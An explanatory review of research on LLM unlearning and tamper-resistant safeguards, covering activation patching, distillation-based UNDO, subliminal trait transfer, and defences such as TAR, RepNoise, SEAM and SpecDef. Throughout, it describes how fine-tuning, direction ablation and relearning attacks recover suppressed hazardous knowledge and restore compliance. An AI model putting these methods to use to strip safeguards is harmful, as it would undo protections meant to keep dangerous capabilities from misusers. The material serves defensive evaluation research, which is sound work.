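Activation patching tests whether a model can use the information in its activations, not just whether an outside classifier can find it there. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) use a full model that was trained on the forget set, a reference model that was not, and an unlearned model. They run the full model on a question and its answer, replace its activations at one layer with the reference model's, and measure how much less probable the answer becomes. This drop, Δ₁, shows how much information about the answer is in the full model's activations at that layer but not in the reference model's. They then repeat the step with the unlearned model's activations to get Δ₂, which should be about equal to Δ₁ if unlearning erased the fact and close to zero if the fact is intact.

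The depth score for one fact is the average of Δ₂/Δ₁ over the layers where Δ₁ exceeds 0.05, with each ratio limited to between 0 and 1 and weighted by Δ₁. A score of 1 means the fact is erased to the level of the reference. For example, if Δ₁ is 2 at one layer and 1 at another, and Δ₂ is 1 at both, the ratios are 0.5 and 1, and the score is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/(2 + 1), or about 0.67.

Lee and colleagues checked the score on models that had never seen half of the forget set, and these scored between 0.455 and 0.496. They also compared 20 measures on 150 unlearned models and on 60 others, half of which had learned the forget set. Their measure did best overall, and early decoding came second. But the test used fictitious authors and a model with 1 billion parameters, and the method needs a reference model that was never trained on the forget set, which is usually missing. Noise like RMU's may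 also produce a high score, because it would make the answer unreadable to the full model and so increase Δ₂, even though the facts were still in the weights.

### Restoring features and neurons

Another approach is to put back part of what unlearning changed and see whether the ability returns. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, did this with image classifiers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, helped them find features specific to the forgotten class, such as birds. They then changed each of those features in the unlearned model:

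new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

Most of the 12 methods tested seemed only to suppress the bird class. Several classifiers went from recognising no birds to recognising all of them. With one method, which resets whole layers, recognition stayed at 0%.

However, one of the 12 methods was retraining without the forgotten class, and the test raised that classifier's accuracy on the class from 0% to 99.6%. Jang, Lee and colleagues conclude that retraining left bird features in place, because it started from a model already pretrained on a large collection of images. That is plausible, and it would mean the retrained model was never a true example of a model without knowledge of birds. The test may also have added the signal that produced the correct answers. If a feature has the value 2 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one, the formula sets it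 to 20, ten times the original value. Because the test "restores" even the model meant to represent removal, restoring another model does not by itself show that its knowledge was only suppressed.

The smaller the change needed to recover knowledge, the stronger the evidence that unlearning only suppressed it. Shone and Dunlap's models had about 460,000 neurons each, and 凤凰网 reports that in several of them, resetting a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the right answers rank first again. With two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers restored nothing and only removed one direction from the activations. The share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. One direction could hardly have contained the answers to hundreds of questions. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous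 knowledge.

### The geometry of activations

Peleg and colleagues look for knowledge without trying to recover it. They give a model a question that names a subject, then the same question with the name disguised, and subtract one set of activations from the other. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. Across ten models, the differences were much more consistent for 96 questions about Harry Potter than for 100 about TOFU's invented authors. Some of that gap may not come from knowledge, because the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world, while the TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, with only 20 questions available for each.

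The measure was less reliable after unlearning. When the attacker put examples in the prompt, scatter had a moderate negative correlation with recovery (−0.51). For other attacks, different measures of the geometry predicted recovery, and the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. A developer could use such a measure to choose which models to test further, but could not treat scatter as proof of removal.

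### Whether recovered answers amount to a capability

An answer that a probe can decode may be of little use, because a probe for multiple-choice answers only has to tell four options apart, while someone planning an attack needs correct instructions over many steps. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared 12 unlearning methods and found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well they worked and fails to reflect what the models write. Multiple-choice accuracy can also make recovery look more complete than it is.

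Removing a direction from the activations of Llama 3 8B models unlearned with RMU and with a variant of it raised their WMDP scores. In a small sample of newly correct answers, however, the model's written reasoning supported the answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for the variant. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted the answer or was unrelated to it. But the reasoning was also poor on questions that the models answered correctly both before and after the change, supporting the answer in 63% of cases for RMU and 60% for the variant. Much of the poor reasoning was therefore due to damage from unlearning, and the models may have retained more knowledge than their written reasoning showed.

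Scores can also recover because fine-tuning repairs a model's general abilities. Fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the RMU model from 28.1% to 69.5% on WMDP's biology questions, while its MMLU score fell from 62.5% to 59.2%. Mathematics problems contain no virology, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning. A model unlearned with gradient difference rose from 26.4% to 54.1% on the same questions, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had badly damaged that model's general abilities, and the mathematics training restored much of them. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* describes a similar case, in which fine-tuning partly repaired a collapsed model instead of restoring the targeted knowledge. The knowledge may have survived in such models too, but the higher score does not show that unlearning had targeted it and failed.

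These cases are a good reason to measure a model's general ability as well as its knowledge of the subject it was meant to forget. For a dangerous capability, they are also a good reason to finish by testing whether the attacked model can do the actual task, with experts checking the results.

### When "removed" is justified

The strongest test of whether a capability has been removed would compare three models that differ as little as possible: the unlearned model, a reference that never learned the subject, and a model that learned it and then learned to refuse. The tester runs the same attacks on all three. The attacks must restore the refusing model's capability, because otherwise they are too weak to detect suppression. They should elicit no more capability from the unlearned model than from the reference, across a range of budgets and learning rates and on facts that the fine-tuning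 data do not reveal. Probes and patching should also find no more of the knowledge in the unlearned model than in the reference. The unlearned model must also have kept its general ability, because otherwise its low scores may reflect broader damage. None of the unlearning studies described here has met all these conditions for hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

Even this evidence would depend on the attacks tested. When an attack restores the capability, the effort it took is an upper bound on the minimum effort needed. A failed attack shows only that the same attack would need more effort than the testers put in, and a better one may need far less. A developer who reports that a model withstood 10,000 updates should therefore say which data, learning rates and methods the testers used, and expect the figure to fall when someone tries others.

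## Copying the wanted behaviour into a fresh network

Unlearning usually leaves much of the hazardous knowledge in the weights, so a developer can then train a new network, starting from fresh weights, to imitate the unlearned model. The new network learns only from the old one's outputs, so it may not pick up knowledge that remains in the old weights but does not appear in those outputs.

### Training on another model's probabilities

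Researchers call this kind of imitation distillation. One model, the teacher, reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Another model, the student, trains to give the same probabilities. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p_T(v) log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an untrained student gives each of them 1/3, the divergence is about 0.30. It reaches zero when the probabilities match. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models.

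Training adjusts the student's score for each token in proportion to p_T − p_S, the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. If the teacher has a fact in its weights but gives the same probabilities as a model without it, the fact doesn't affect these adjustments, so a student that starts from random weights has no way to learn it. But a student that already has the fact in its weights can keep it while learning to match those probabilities.

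### Two students of one teacher

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared these two kinds of student in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what data each had been trained on. The language experiment used models of about 100 million parameters. The reference model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Another model, called the oracle, trained only on the English to show how a model without Korean behaves. A second experiment used models of about 300 million parameters, with a reference model that learned all four arithmetic operations and an oracle that learned only addition and subtraction.

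The researchers distilled the oracle into two students. One started as a copy of the reference model and the other started with random weights. The distillation text included Korean, so both students learned to predict Korean as badly as the oracle did, and the KL divergence from the oracle approached zero for both. They then fine-tuned the oracle and both students on about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of what the reference model had originally seen. They tried ten learning rates and used the best result for the attacker at each point in the fine-tuning.

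The student that began with random weights relearned Korean slowly, at nearly the same rate as the oracle, while the student that began as the reference model relearned it quickly. Multiplication and division showed the same pattern, which held at every learning rate. Even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50%, so the evidence is the gap between the relearning curves.

This is strong evidence that a model's behaviour does not determine what its weights hold. The students differed only in their starting weights; they had the same architecture, teacher and training text, and ended up with nearly the same outputs. One student imitated a model that truly lacked the capability almost perfectly and still relearned it fast, so poor imitation cannot be the only reason current unlearning methods fail.

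The match was close but not exact, and the experiment does not show which part of the old ability survived. Relearning speed can also be misleading, since Rosati and colleagues found that the order of training can change recovery time even when the weights contain the same amount of information about the data.

Two later studies support the same conclusion. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) froze the internal features of unlearned models, replaced the final layer that turns those features into answers, and trained the new layer on the retain set and half the forget set. After this training, models whose features were further from a retrained model's also behaved less like the retrained model. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compared models that had lost a skill with models that had never learned it. For one rule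 of a text notation for molecules, the models that had never learned the skill needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn it as those that had lost it. For subject–verb agreement in 300-million-parameter models, the ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.7, so having once had a skill did not always help.

### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who had an oracle could release it, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with an unlearned version of the reference model and distilled that into a student with random weights. They tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token equal probability when it reads forget-set text. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about what a model would get by guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

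With all three methods, the distilled student relearned more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The weakest result came from RMU in arithmetic, where unlearning had left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. Distillation does not make up for poor unlearning, because a student can only be as good as the outputs it copies.

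The method needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering the data by hand would mean labelling all of it. A commenter on the researchers' blog post, *distillation robustifies unlearning*, objected that this advantage may be small, because a developer could train a classifier on the same few labels and use it to filter the rest of the data. The researchers replied that harmful abilities can arise from combinations of harmless text, which makes it hard to know in advance what to filter. With unlearning, a developer can see what the model does and adjust before distilling.

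### Damaging the model and repairing it

Distilling into random weights took about as many updates as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student partway between the old weights and random ones:

1. Unlearn the capability with an existing method. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage the copy's weights. The result is the student.
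3. Distil the teacher into the student until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The damaged weights are

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_teacher + α β N

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, α sets how much of the old weight to replace, and β scales the noise. Take a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from scratch.

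Despite the name, most of the damage in this example comes from shrinking the weight, and Lee and colleagues found that α mattered much more than β. Shrinking alone destroys no information, because if β = 0, anyone could divide the damaged weights by 1 − α and get the teacher back exactly. Any lasting removal must therefore come from the third step, in which the student may end up with different weights from the teacher's.

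The researchers measured robustness on a scale from the unlearned model to one retrained on filtered data:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P is performance on the forgotten task after the relearning attack. If an attack brought the unlearned model to 80%, the filtered model to 50% and the UNDO model to 65%, robustness would be 0.5.

More damage made the model more robust but took longer to repair. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in line with computation, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 to improve meaningfully. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of filtering with 60–80% of the computation. Reaching half of that robustness took about 30%. The commenter had hoped for nearly full robustness at 1% and called this "brutally expensive", but later accepted that a low-compute UNDO run could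 be a useful trial before a full distillation.

Distillation may need less compute than it took in these experiments. The researchers were surprised that it took as long as pretraining, and suggest that they may have used poor distillation settings or trained the original models too briefly. A company that already plans to distil a model would need little extra compute to run unlearning first.

### Hazardous knowledge in a 2-billion-parameter model

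Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, with the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They unlearned with MaxEnt or RMU, set α to 0.25 and β to 0, and distilled on 300 million tokens. They then tried relearning attacks that varied the data, format and learning rate. UNDO slowed relearning in both fields and with both unlearning methods.

UNDO also weakened the model, lowering MMLU scores by about five points on average. Once the researchers took this into account, UNDO was no better than existing methods at combining robustness with general ability. More damage lowered the scores further. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After distillation, the score was 49% with α = 0.25, 37% with α = 0.35 and 25%, the level of guessing, with α = 0.6.

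The researchers blame insufficient distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's original training data, while the smaller models had needed 20–35% of theirs to recover at α = 0.6. For Gemma, that share would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. The explanation is plausible, but nobody knows whether a large model would recover with that much distillation. The test also didn't include a version of Gemma that had never seen the hazardous text, so it shows that relearning was slower but not that the knowledge was removed. There seems to be no published replication of UNDO on a larger model.

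### What the teacher's probabilities give away

Distillation transfers everything that the teacher's probabilities reveal, including answers the teacher would never output. The blog post gives the example of a company with data centres in two places, one of them secret. A developer deletes every sentence about the secret site but keeps a harmless sentence about the other site. When the teacher is given "The company's data centre is in", it assigns a high probability to both places, so the student learns the secret location from the harmless sentence.

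Similarly, in an early experiment, the researchers removed the forget set from the distillation text but did not unlearn the teacher, and the student still did well on the forget set. Unlearning the teacher first isn't always enough either. In another experiment, they made a small model unlearn how to tell children's stories involving trees, then distilled that model into a student, which remained vulnerable to relearning. Stories with and without trees have much in common, so the teacher's predictions on permitted stories probably still carried information about the forbidden ones.

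Filtering the distillation text worked well for English and Korean, which are much easier to separate. Dangerous biology is more like the tree stories, because it shares most of its vocabulary and facts with ordinary biology. Letting even a little of it through the filter could matter. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, small chess models that kept 3% of the training examples with positions in check recovered the skill with a quarter as much training as models that kept none.

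### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues took a model with a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and trained a student on the lists. The student developed a preference for owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning. It occurred when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was Qwen.

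Anthropic explains the result with a theorem that requires the same starting weights. A simplified version shows why. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any text, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J is a matrix of the rates at which the outputs change with the weights. One training step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, moves the student by

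Δθ = η JᵀJ d

and the part of this movement in the direction of d is proportional to

d · Δθ = η ‖Jd‖²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights whatever the text is about, unless the trait has no effect on the teacher's outputs for that text. The argument does not apply to a student with unrelated weights, because its outputs depend on its weights in a different way.

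Subliminal learning can also transfer skills. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. A copy of the original model reached 59.8% after training on the first model's answers to unrelated questions. They also taught a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random network, a task that could not have appeared in pretraining. A student learned only the format of the answers from unrelated text alone, but it learned part of the skill from the teacher's probabilities on that text, and UNDO also uses probabilities.

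Different starting weights reduce subliminal learning but do not always prevent it. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) shows that subliminal learning does not require closely matched starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave teachers a favourite animal and trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how far those students exceeded their own controls. The table shows the results for Pythia models, most of them with 160 million parameters.

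| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

When students trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, sharing a starting point gave no consistent advantage. Much of that transfer came from the probabilities of the animal names. In one test with models of different sizes, almost no transfer remained after the researchers left those names out of the loss. So the main danger for a fresh student seems to be the information directly visible in the teacher's probabilities, and better unlearning could reduce that danger.

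### A damaged copy of the teacher

UNDO's student is not fresh, because it starts with a scaled-down version of the teacher's weights. In the notation of the theorem, the difference between them is

d = α (θ_teacher − βN)

so distillation could pull the student back towards the teacher, including the weights that hold the suppressed capability. The argument is reliable only when d is small, which makes the risk clearest at low α. It also concerns the weights as a whole. The particular weights that hold the suppressed knowledge might not move back if they have little effect on the teacher's outputs.

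The available experiments do not settle the matter. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding noise to a model's weights made subliminal learning 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. But they gave the teacher and student the same noise, while UNDO damages only the student. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports that matching the original model's outputs restored the ability almost perfectly in damaged copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the similarity of the internal representations reached only 0.89 out of 1. Repair therefore need not restore all of the teacher's internal representations, though it may restore much of them.

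Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a possible safeguard in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They compare the weight changes produced by several datasets from one teacher and remove a direction common to all of them. This suppressed animal preferences without the researchers having to know which animal to look for. A dangerous capability may not produce such a consistent direction, and in UNDO the useful abilities that distillation restores could also produce one.

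Lee and colleagues found that UNDO models with low α relearn faster. This may be because the damaged student still contains the knowledge, or because the teacher's outputs help to restore it. A developer could test which explanation is right by making two identical damaged copies and repairing one with the unlearned teacher and the other with an oracle. If the copy repaired with the unlearned teacher relearned faster, the teacher would be passing on knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove.

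## Training a model to resist relearning

Distillation slows relearning by replacing the weights that held the old knowledge. Other researchers keep the network and train it to relearn slowly. They want harmful fine-tuning of the released weights to take so long, or damage the model so much, that an attacker gives up. Tse and colleagues describe the aim as making safeguards about as costly to remove as fully retraining the model.

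*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen of these defences. An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can try to prevent either. Twelve mainly try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, which the survey calls anchoring. The other three let the model learn it but try to make that training ruin the model's general ability. The survey calls this self-destruction.

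The survey also identifies four templates for the defences' loss functions. All four build on an ordinary alignment loss, L_align, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does well on harmless tasks. L_c is the part of L_align that covers harmless tasks, and L_h is the loss on harmful answers, which the attacker wants to reduce.

| Template | Loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stay safe under small changes | max over δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λL_c(θ) | Sharpness-aware unlearning, Vaccine, VAA |
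| Scramble harmful information | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | RepNoise |
| Rehearse the attack | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′) | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Tie harmful learning to damage | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM, SDD |

Here δ is a small change to the weights or activations, θ′ is the model after a simulated attack, and α, β and λ are constants. R, R_purge and L_couple are penalties that vary by method.

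### Safety under small changes

Sharpness-aware unlearning adapts a general training technique to unlearning. Let L_u be the unlearning loss, which is low when the model fails to reproduce the forget set. Ordinary unlearning lowers L_u at the current weights. The sharpness-aware version lowers the worst value of L_u anywhere within a distance ρ of them. For small ρ, the worst change points along the gradient, so

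max L_u(θ + δ) ≈ L_u(θ) + ρ ‖∇L_u(θ)‖

Suppose one set of weights has an unlearning loss of 0.10 and a gradient of length 5, and another has a loss of 0.15 and a gradient of length 1. The worst losses within a distance of ρ = 0.05 are 0.35 and 0.20, so the second scores better under this method. Its unlearning is slightly less complete, but a small change to the weights undoes less of it. The training does not protect against fine-tuning that moves the weights further than ρ.

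### Harmful activations as noise

RepNoise, from *Representation Noising* (2024), raises the loss on harmful answers and also pushes the activations they produce towards random noise. It measures how far the activations are from noise by the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2E[k(a, g)]

where a and a′ are activations from harmful text, g and g′ are samples of noise, and k scores how similar two points are. If the activations are distributed exactly like the noise, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. Unlike RMU, RepNoise applies its penalty layer by layer and aims for a whole cloud of noise instead of a single vector. The hope is that fine-tuning will then find little structure from which to rebuild the harmful behaviour.

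RepNoise's success depended heavily on the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. At the same learning rate, it withstood three passes through the attack data with one seed but failed within one pass with another. The paper calls this sensitivity a limitation and gives it as the reason for not reporting averages over seeds.

### Rehearsing the attack

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The developer starts with a model that already has some safeguard, such as refusals or unlearning, and repeats three steps:

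1. Fine-tune a copy of the model with an attack drawn from a prepared set.
2. Measure how safe the copy still is at points along the attack.
3. Update the original weights so that the attacked copy would be safer.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the loss as

E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λL_ret(θ)

where the average runs over the simulated attacks. When the aim is to preserve refusals, L_TR is a DPO loss that favours a refusal over a harmful answer. For hazardous knowledge, TAR can instead reward the attacked copy for spreading its probability over many tokens. L_ret keeps the model's predictions good on harmless text and its activations close to their original values.

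Two simpler methods simulate a single update. Booster penalises any fall in harmful loss after that update, to make harmful behaviour harder to learn. CTRAP instead trains the updated model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token, so that harmful training will make the model useless.

### Making harmful training backfire

SEAM does not simulate an attack. It compares the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, g_h, with the gradient of the loss on harmless ones, g_b, and trains the model to make their cosine similarity as low as possible:

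L_couple = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

A small attack step changes the weights by −ηg_h, where η is the learning rate and g_h is the gradient of the harmful loss. If g_b is the gradient of the harmless loss, the step changes the harmless loss by about −η(g_h · g_b), which is an increase when the two gradients point in opposing directions. For example, if g_h has length 2, g_b has length 3, their cosine similarity is −0.5 and η = 0.01, one step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.04 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.03. SEAM also trains refusals and raises the loss on harmful answers, so it combines resistance with self-destruction.

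SDD uses training data for the same purpose. It trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text. Undoing this behavior is meant to also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

### How a delay runs out

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all these defences share a weakness, because each trains the model against only a limited version of what an attacker might do, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack, and nothing maintains the protection after release. For example, once fine-tuning has moved the weights far enough, the gradients that SEAM set against each other may no longer be opposed.

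The two-weight network introduced at the start shows how a defence can work well and then fail. Its output is wu, and an attacker trains it from w = 0 towards an output of 1. Suppose a defence has reduced u from 1 to 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the undefended network's output passes 0.5 after about 60 updates, while the defended network's output is still below 0.01. But the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so as one weight grows, the other grows faster. The defended network's output passes 0.5 after about 300 updates. A developer who stopped testing at 64 updates would have seen almost no learning.

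Real models may fail differently, but TAR's results follow a similar pattern. Its developers trained against attacks of 64 updates, then ran the same 1,000-update attack five times, changing only the order of the data. The loss stayed on a plateau for about 500 updates in every run, and after that the results varied. The resistance eventually ran out, but it lasted far longer than the simulated attacks used in training would suggest.

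### Attacks with different settings

That test of data order was a response to criticism. According to Zloczower and colleagues, Qi and colleagues had re-examined RepNoise and TAR in a paper that came after their study of first tokens. Changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data overturned conclusions from the original evaluations. TAR's developers confirmed that its resistance varied with data order. They also found that their software had been replacing the seeds they chose with a default one.

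How much a defense slows relearning also depends on the learning rate. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several defended versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on hazardous biology. At their lowest learning rate, the TAR model scored only 31% on WMDP's biology questions after 510 updates. At ten times that rate, it passed 60% after about 66 updates, while the RepNoise model took 30 updates and the ordinary Llama model took 20. TAR did slow relearning, but by much less than the result at the lowest rate suggests.

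### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues ran the same attack for longer. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for 3,375 updates at each of three learning rates, making 72 runs in total. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

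All 72 models were more harmful after the attack than at release, with harmfulness scores rising by 0.372 on average. A rise alone is weak evidence that a defence failed, since the smallest was only 0.022. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is a stronger test. On Llama 3.1, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. The attack also did not reduce general ability in Llama 2 defended with Vaccine, whose harmfulness score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while its score on ordinary questions also rose.

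VAA on a model called Zephyr was the exception. VAA resembles sharpness-aware unlearning, but it protects refusals and gives extra weight to the safety examples on which the model does worst. With VAA, Zephyr's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate, but its accuracy on ordinary questions was 42.5% even before the attack, compared with 66.4% for undefended Zephyr. The judge gives useful answers higher harmfulness scores, so the low score may partly reflect a weaker model. On Qwen3, VAA came closer to self-destruction. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and fell back to 0.241, while accuracy on ordinary questions dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%.

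Each run used a single seed, and the researchers did not test TAR, RepNoise or SEAM. They also adapted sharpness-aware unlearning from hazardous biology to harmful requests in general, so its result does not show how well the method prevents a model from relearning hazardous biology.

### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had been released with added defences. They used nine attacks: two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six used harmful data, and one altered the model's internal representations as it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers searched 40 settings for the one that made the model most harmful. They accepted only settings that lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search can pick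 a model that complies with everything but has little ability left. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. TAR did best among the five defended models, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12, but it also cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from 45% to about 18%. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

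Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four defences, including Booster and SDD, changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some defences worked against a weaker attacker. When the attack was limited to 64 updates and only 2% of the data was harmful, a carefully tuned Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A company that sells fine-tuning might be able to impose such limits, but nobody can impose them on a downloaded model. Under the full attack, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 with every version of the defences tuned this way.

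Both this benchmark and the 72 runs mainly test whether refusals survive. A little training is enough to restore compliance, so a defence could fail these tests and still slow the relearning of hazardous knowledge. The biology results for TAR and RepNoise are more relevant to relearning. With most learning rates, these defences delayed it by tens of updates.

### Simulating longer attacks

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that methods such as TAR train against only a narrow class of attacks. It suggests using more varied attacks, running the defence for much longer, or starting it during pretraining.

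Longer simulations are expensive because TAR starts a new attack for every update to the original model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper method, PATCHER, that reuses each attack. It fine-tunes a copy on harmful data for 300 updates and records the total change in the weights, d. It then trains the original model for 1,000 updates to minimise

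αL_safe(θ + d) + (1 − α)L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the loss on safe answers. The model therefore learns to give safe answers both as it is and with the recorded attack added to its weights. Fifteen rounds of this took 2.25 hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training.

In the main test, attackers fine-tuned the model for 2,000 updates on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The model then complied with 18.2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 56.0% after ordinary safety training, 57.4% with Booster and 72.6% with Vaccine. TAR did worst, at 91.2%, but it did much better in other studies, so this result may reflect how it was set up here more than the method itself.

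PATCHER's training had used harmful examples from the same collection as the attack data. With attack data from two other collections, PATCHER's compliance rates were 37.1% and 71.4%, compared with 70.4% and 76.1% for ordinary safety training. The protection almost disappeared in the second case, and it also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 updates helped a lot, but lengthening it further brought smaller gains. In the paper's theory, a bound on the error in the defence's training signal grows with the number of updates the real attack runs beyond the simulated one, which suggests one reason to simulate long attacks. The attacker chooses how many updates to run once the developer has finished training, so the developer cannot ensure that the simulated attack is as long as the real one.

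### How curvature limits the speed of learning

Given these failures, some researchers have asked whether a developer could mathematically guarantee slow learning. They start with curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Curvature differs depending on the direction in which the weights move, and the highest curvature limits the learning rate.

Take a loss with two weights, ½(10,000a² + b²). One update multiplies a by 1 − 10,000η and b by 1 − η. If η exceeds 0.0002, a grows with each update and training breaks down. With η = 0.0001, a reaches its best value in one update, but b needs about 6,900 updates just to get halfway. The general guarantees have the same form. For smooth, bowl-shaped losses, Nesterov's method, the best possible one that uses only gradients, is sure to get within ε of the lowest loss after about

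√(2LD²/ε) updates

where D is the distance to the best weights and L is a bound on the curvature. If L becomes 100 times larger, the guaranteed number of updates becomes ten times larger.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues consider three ways to slow an attacker down. A developer could trap training in a poor solution, but such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find. The developer could also move the weights far from any harmful solution, but pretrained weights are usually already close to good solutions for new tasks. The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss.

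### Slowing training without changing the outputs

Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), raises the curvature without changing what the model does. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by b and then by a, and both equal 1. Changing b to 1,000 and a to 0.001 leaves the product the same. But with a squared-error loss and an input of 1, the curvature with respect to a is b², so it rises from 1 to a million. The learning rate must now stay below about 0.000002, which is so low that ordinary weights hardly move. Because computers store weights with limited precision, rounding may erase such small changes entirely.

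In a real model, a and b are matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that, under conditions on how the network's layers align, a large singular value in one matrix makes the curvature of the loss large. SpecDef scales up the largest singular values of a few matrices and adds a layer next to each to cancel the effect on the model's output.

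The researchers used a factor of 10,000 on a Llama model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Attempts to retrain it on biology wrecked the model within about 10 to 20 updates at all five learning rates, which they count as a successful defence. They needed a factor of a million to stop harmful fine-tuning as reliably on another dataset. Scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by at most one point, even with a factor of a billion. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to publish a model's weights.

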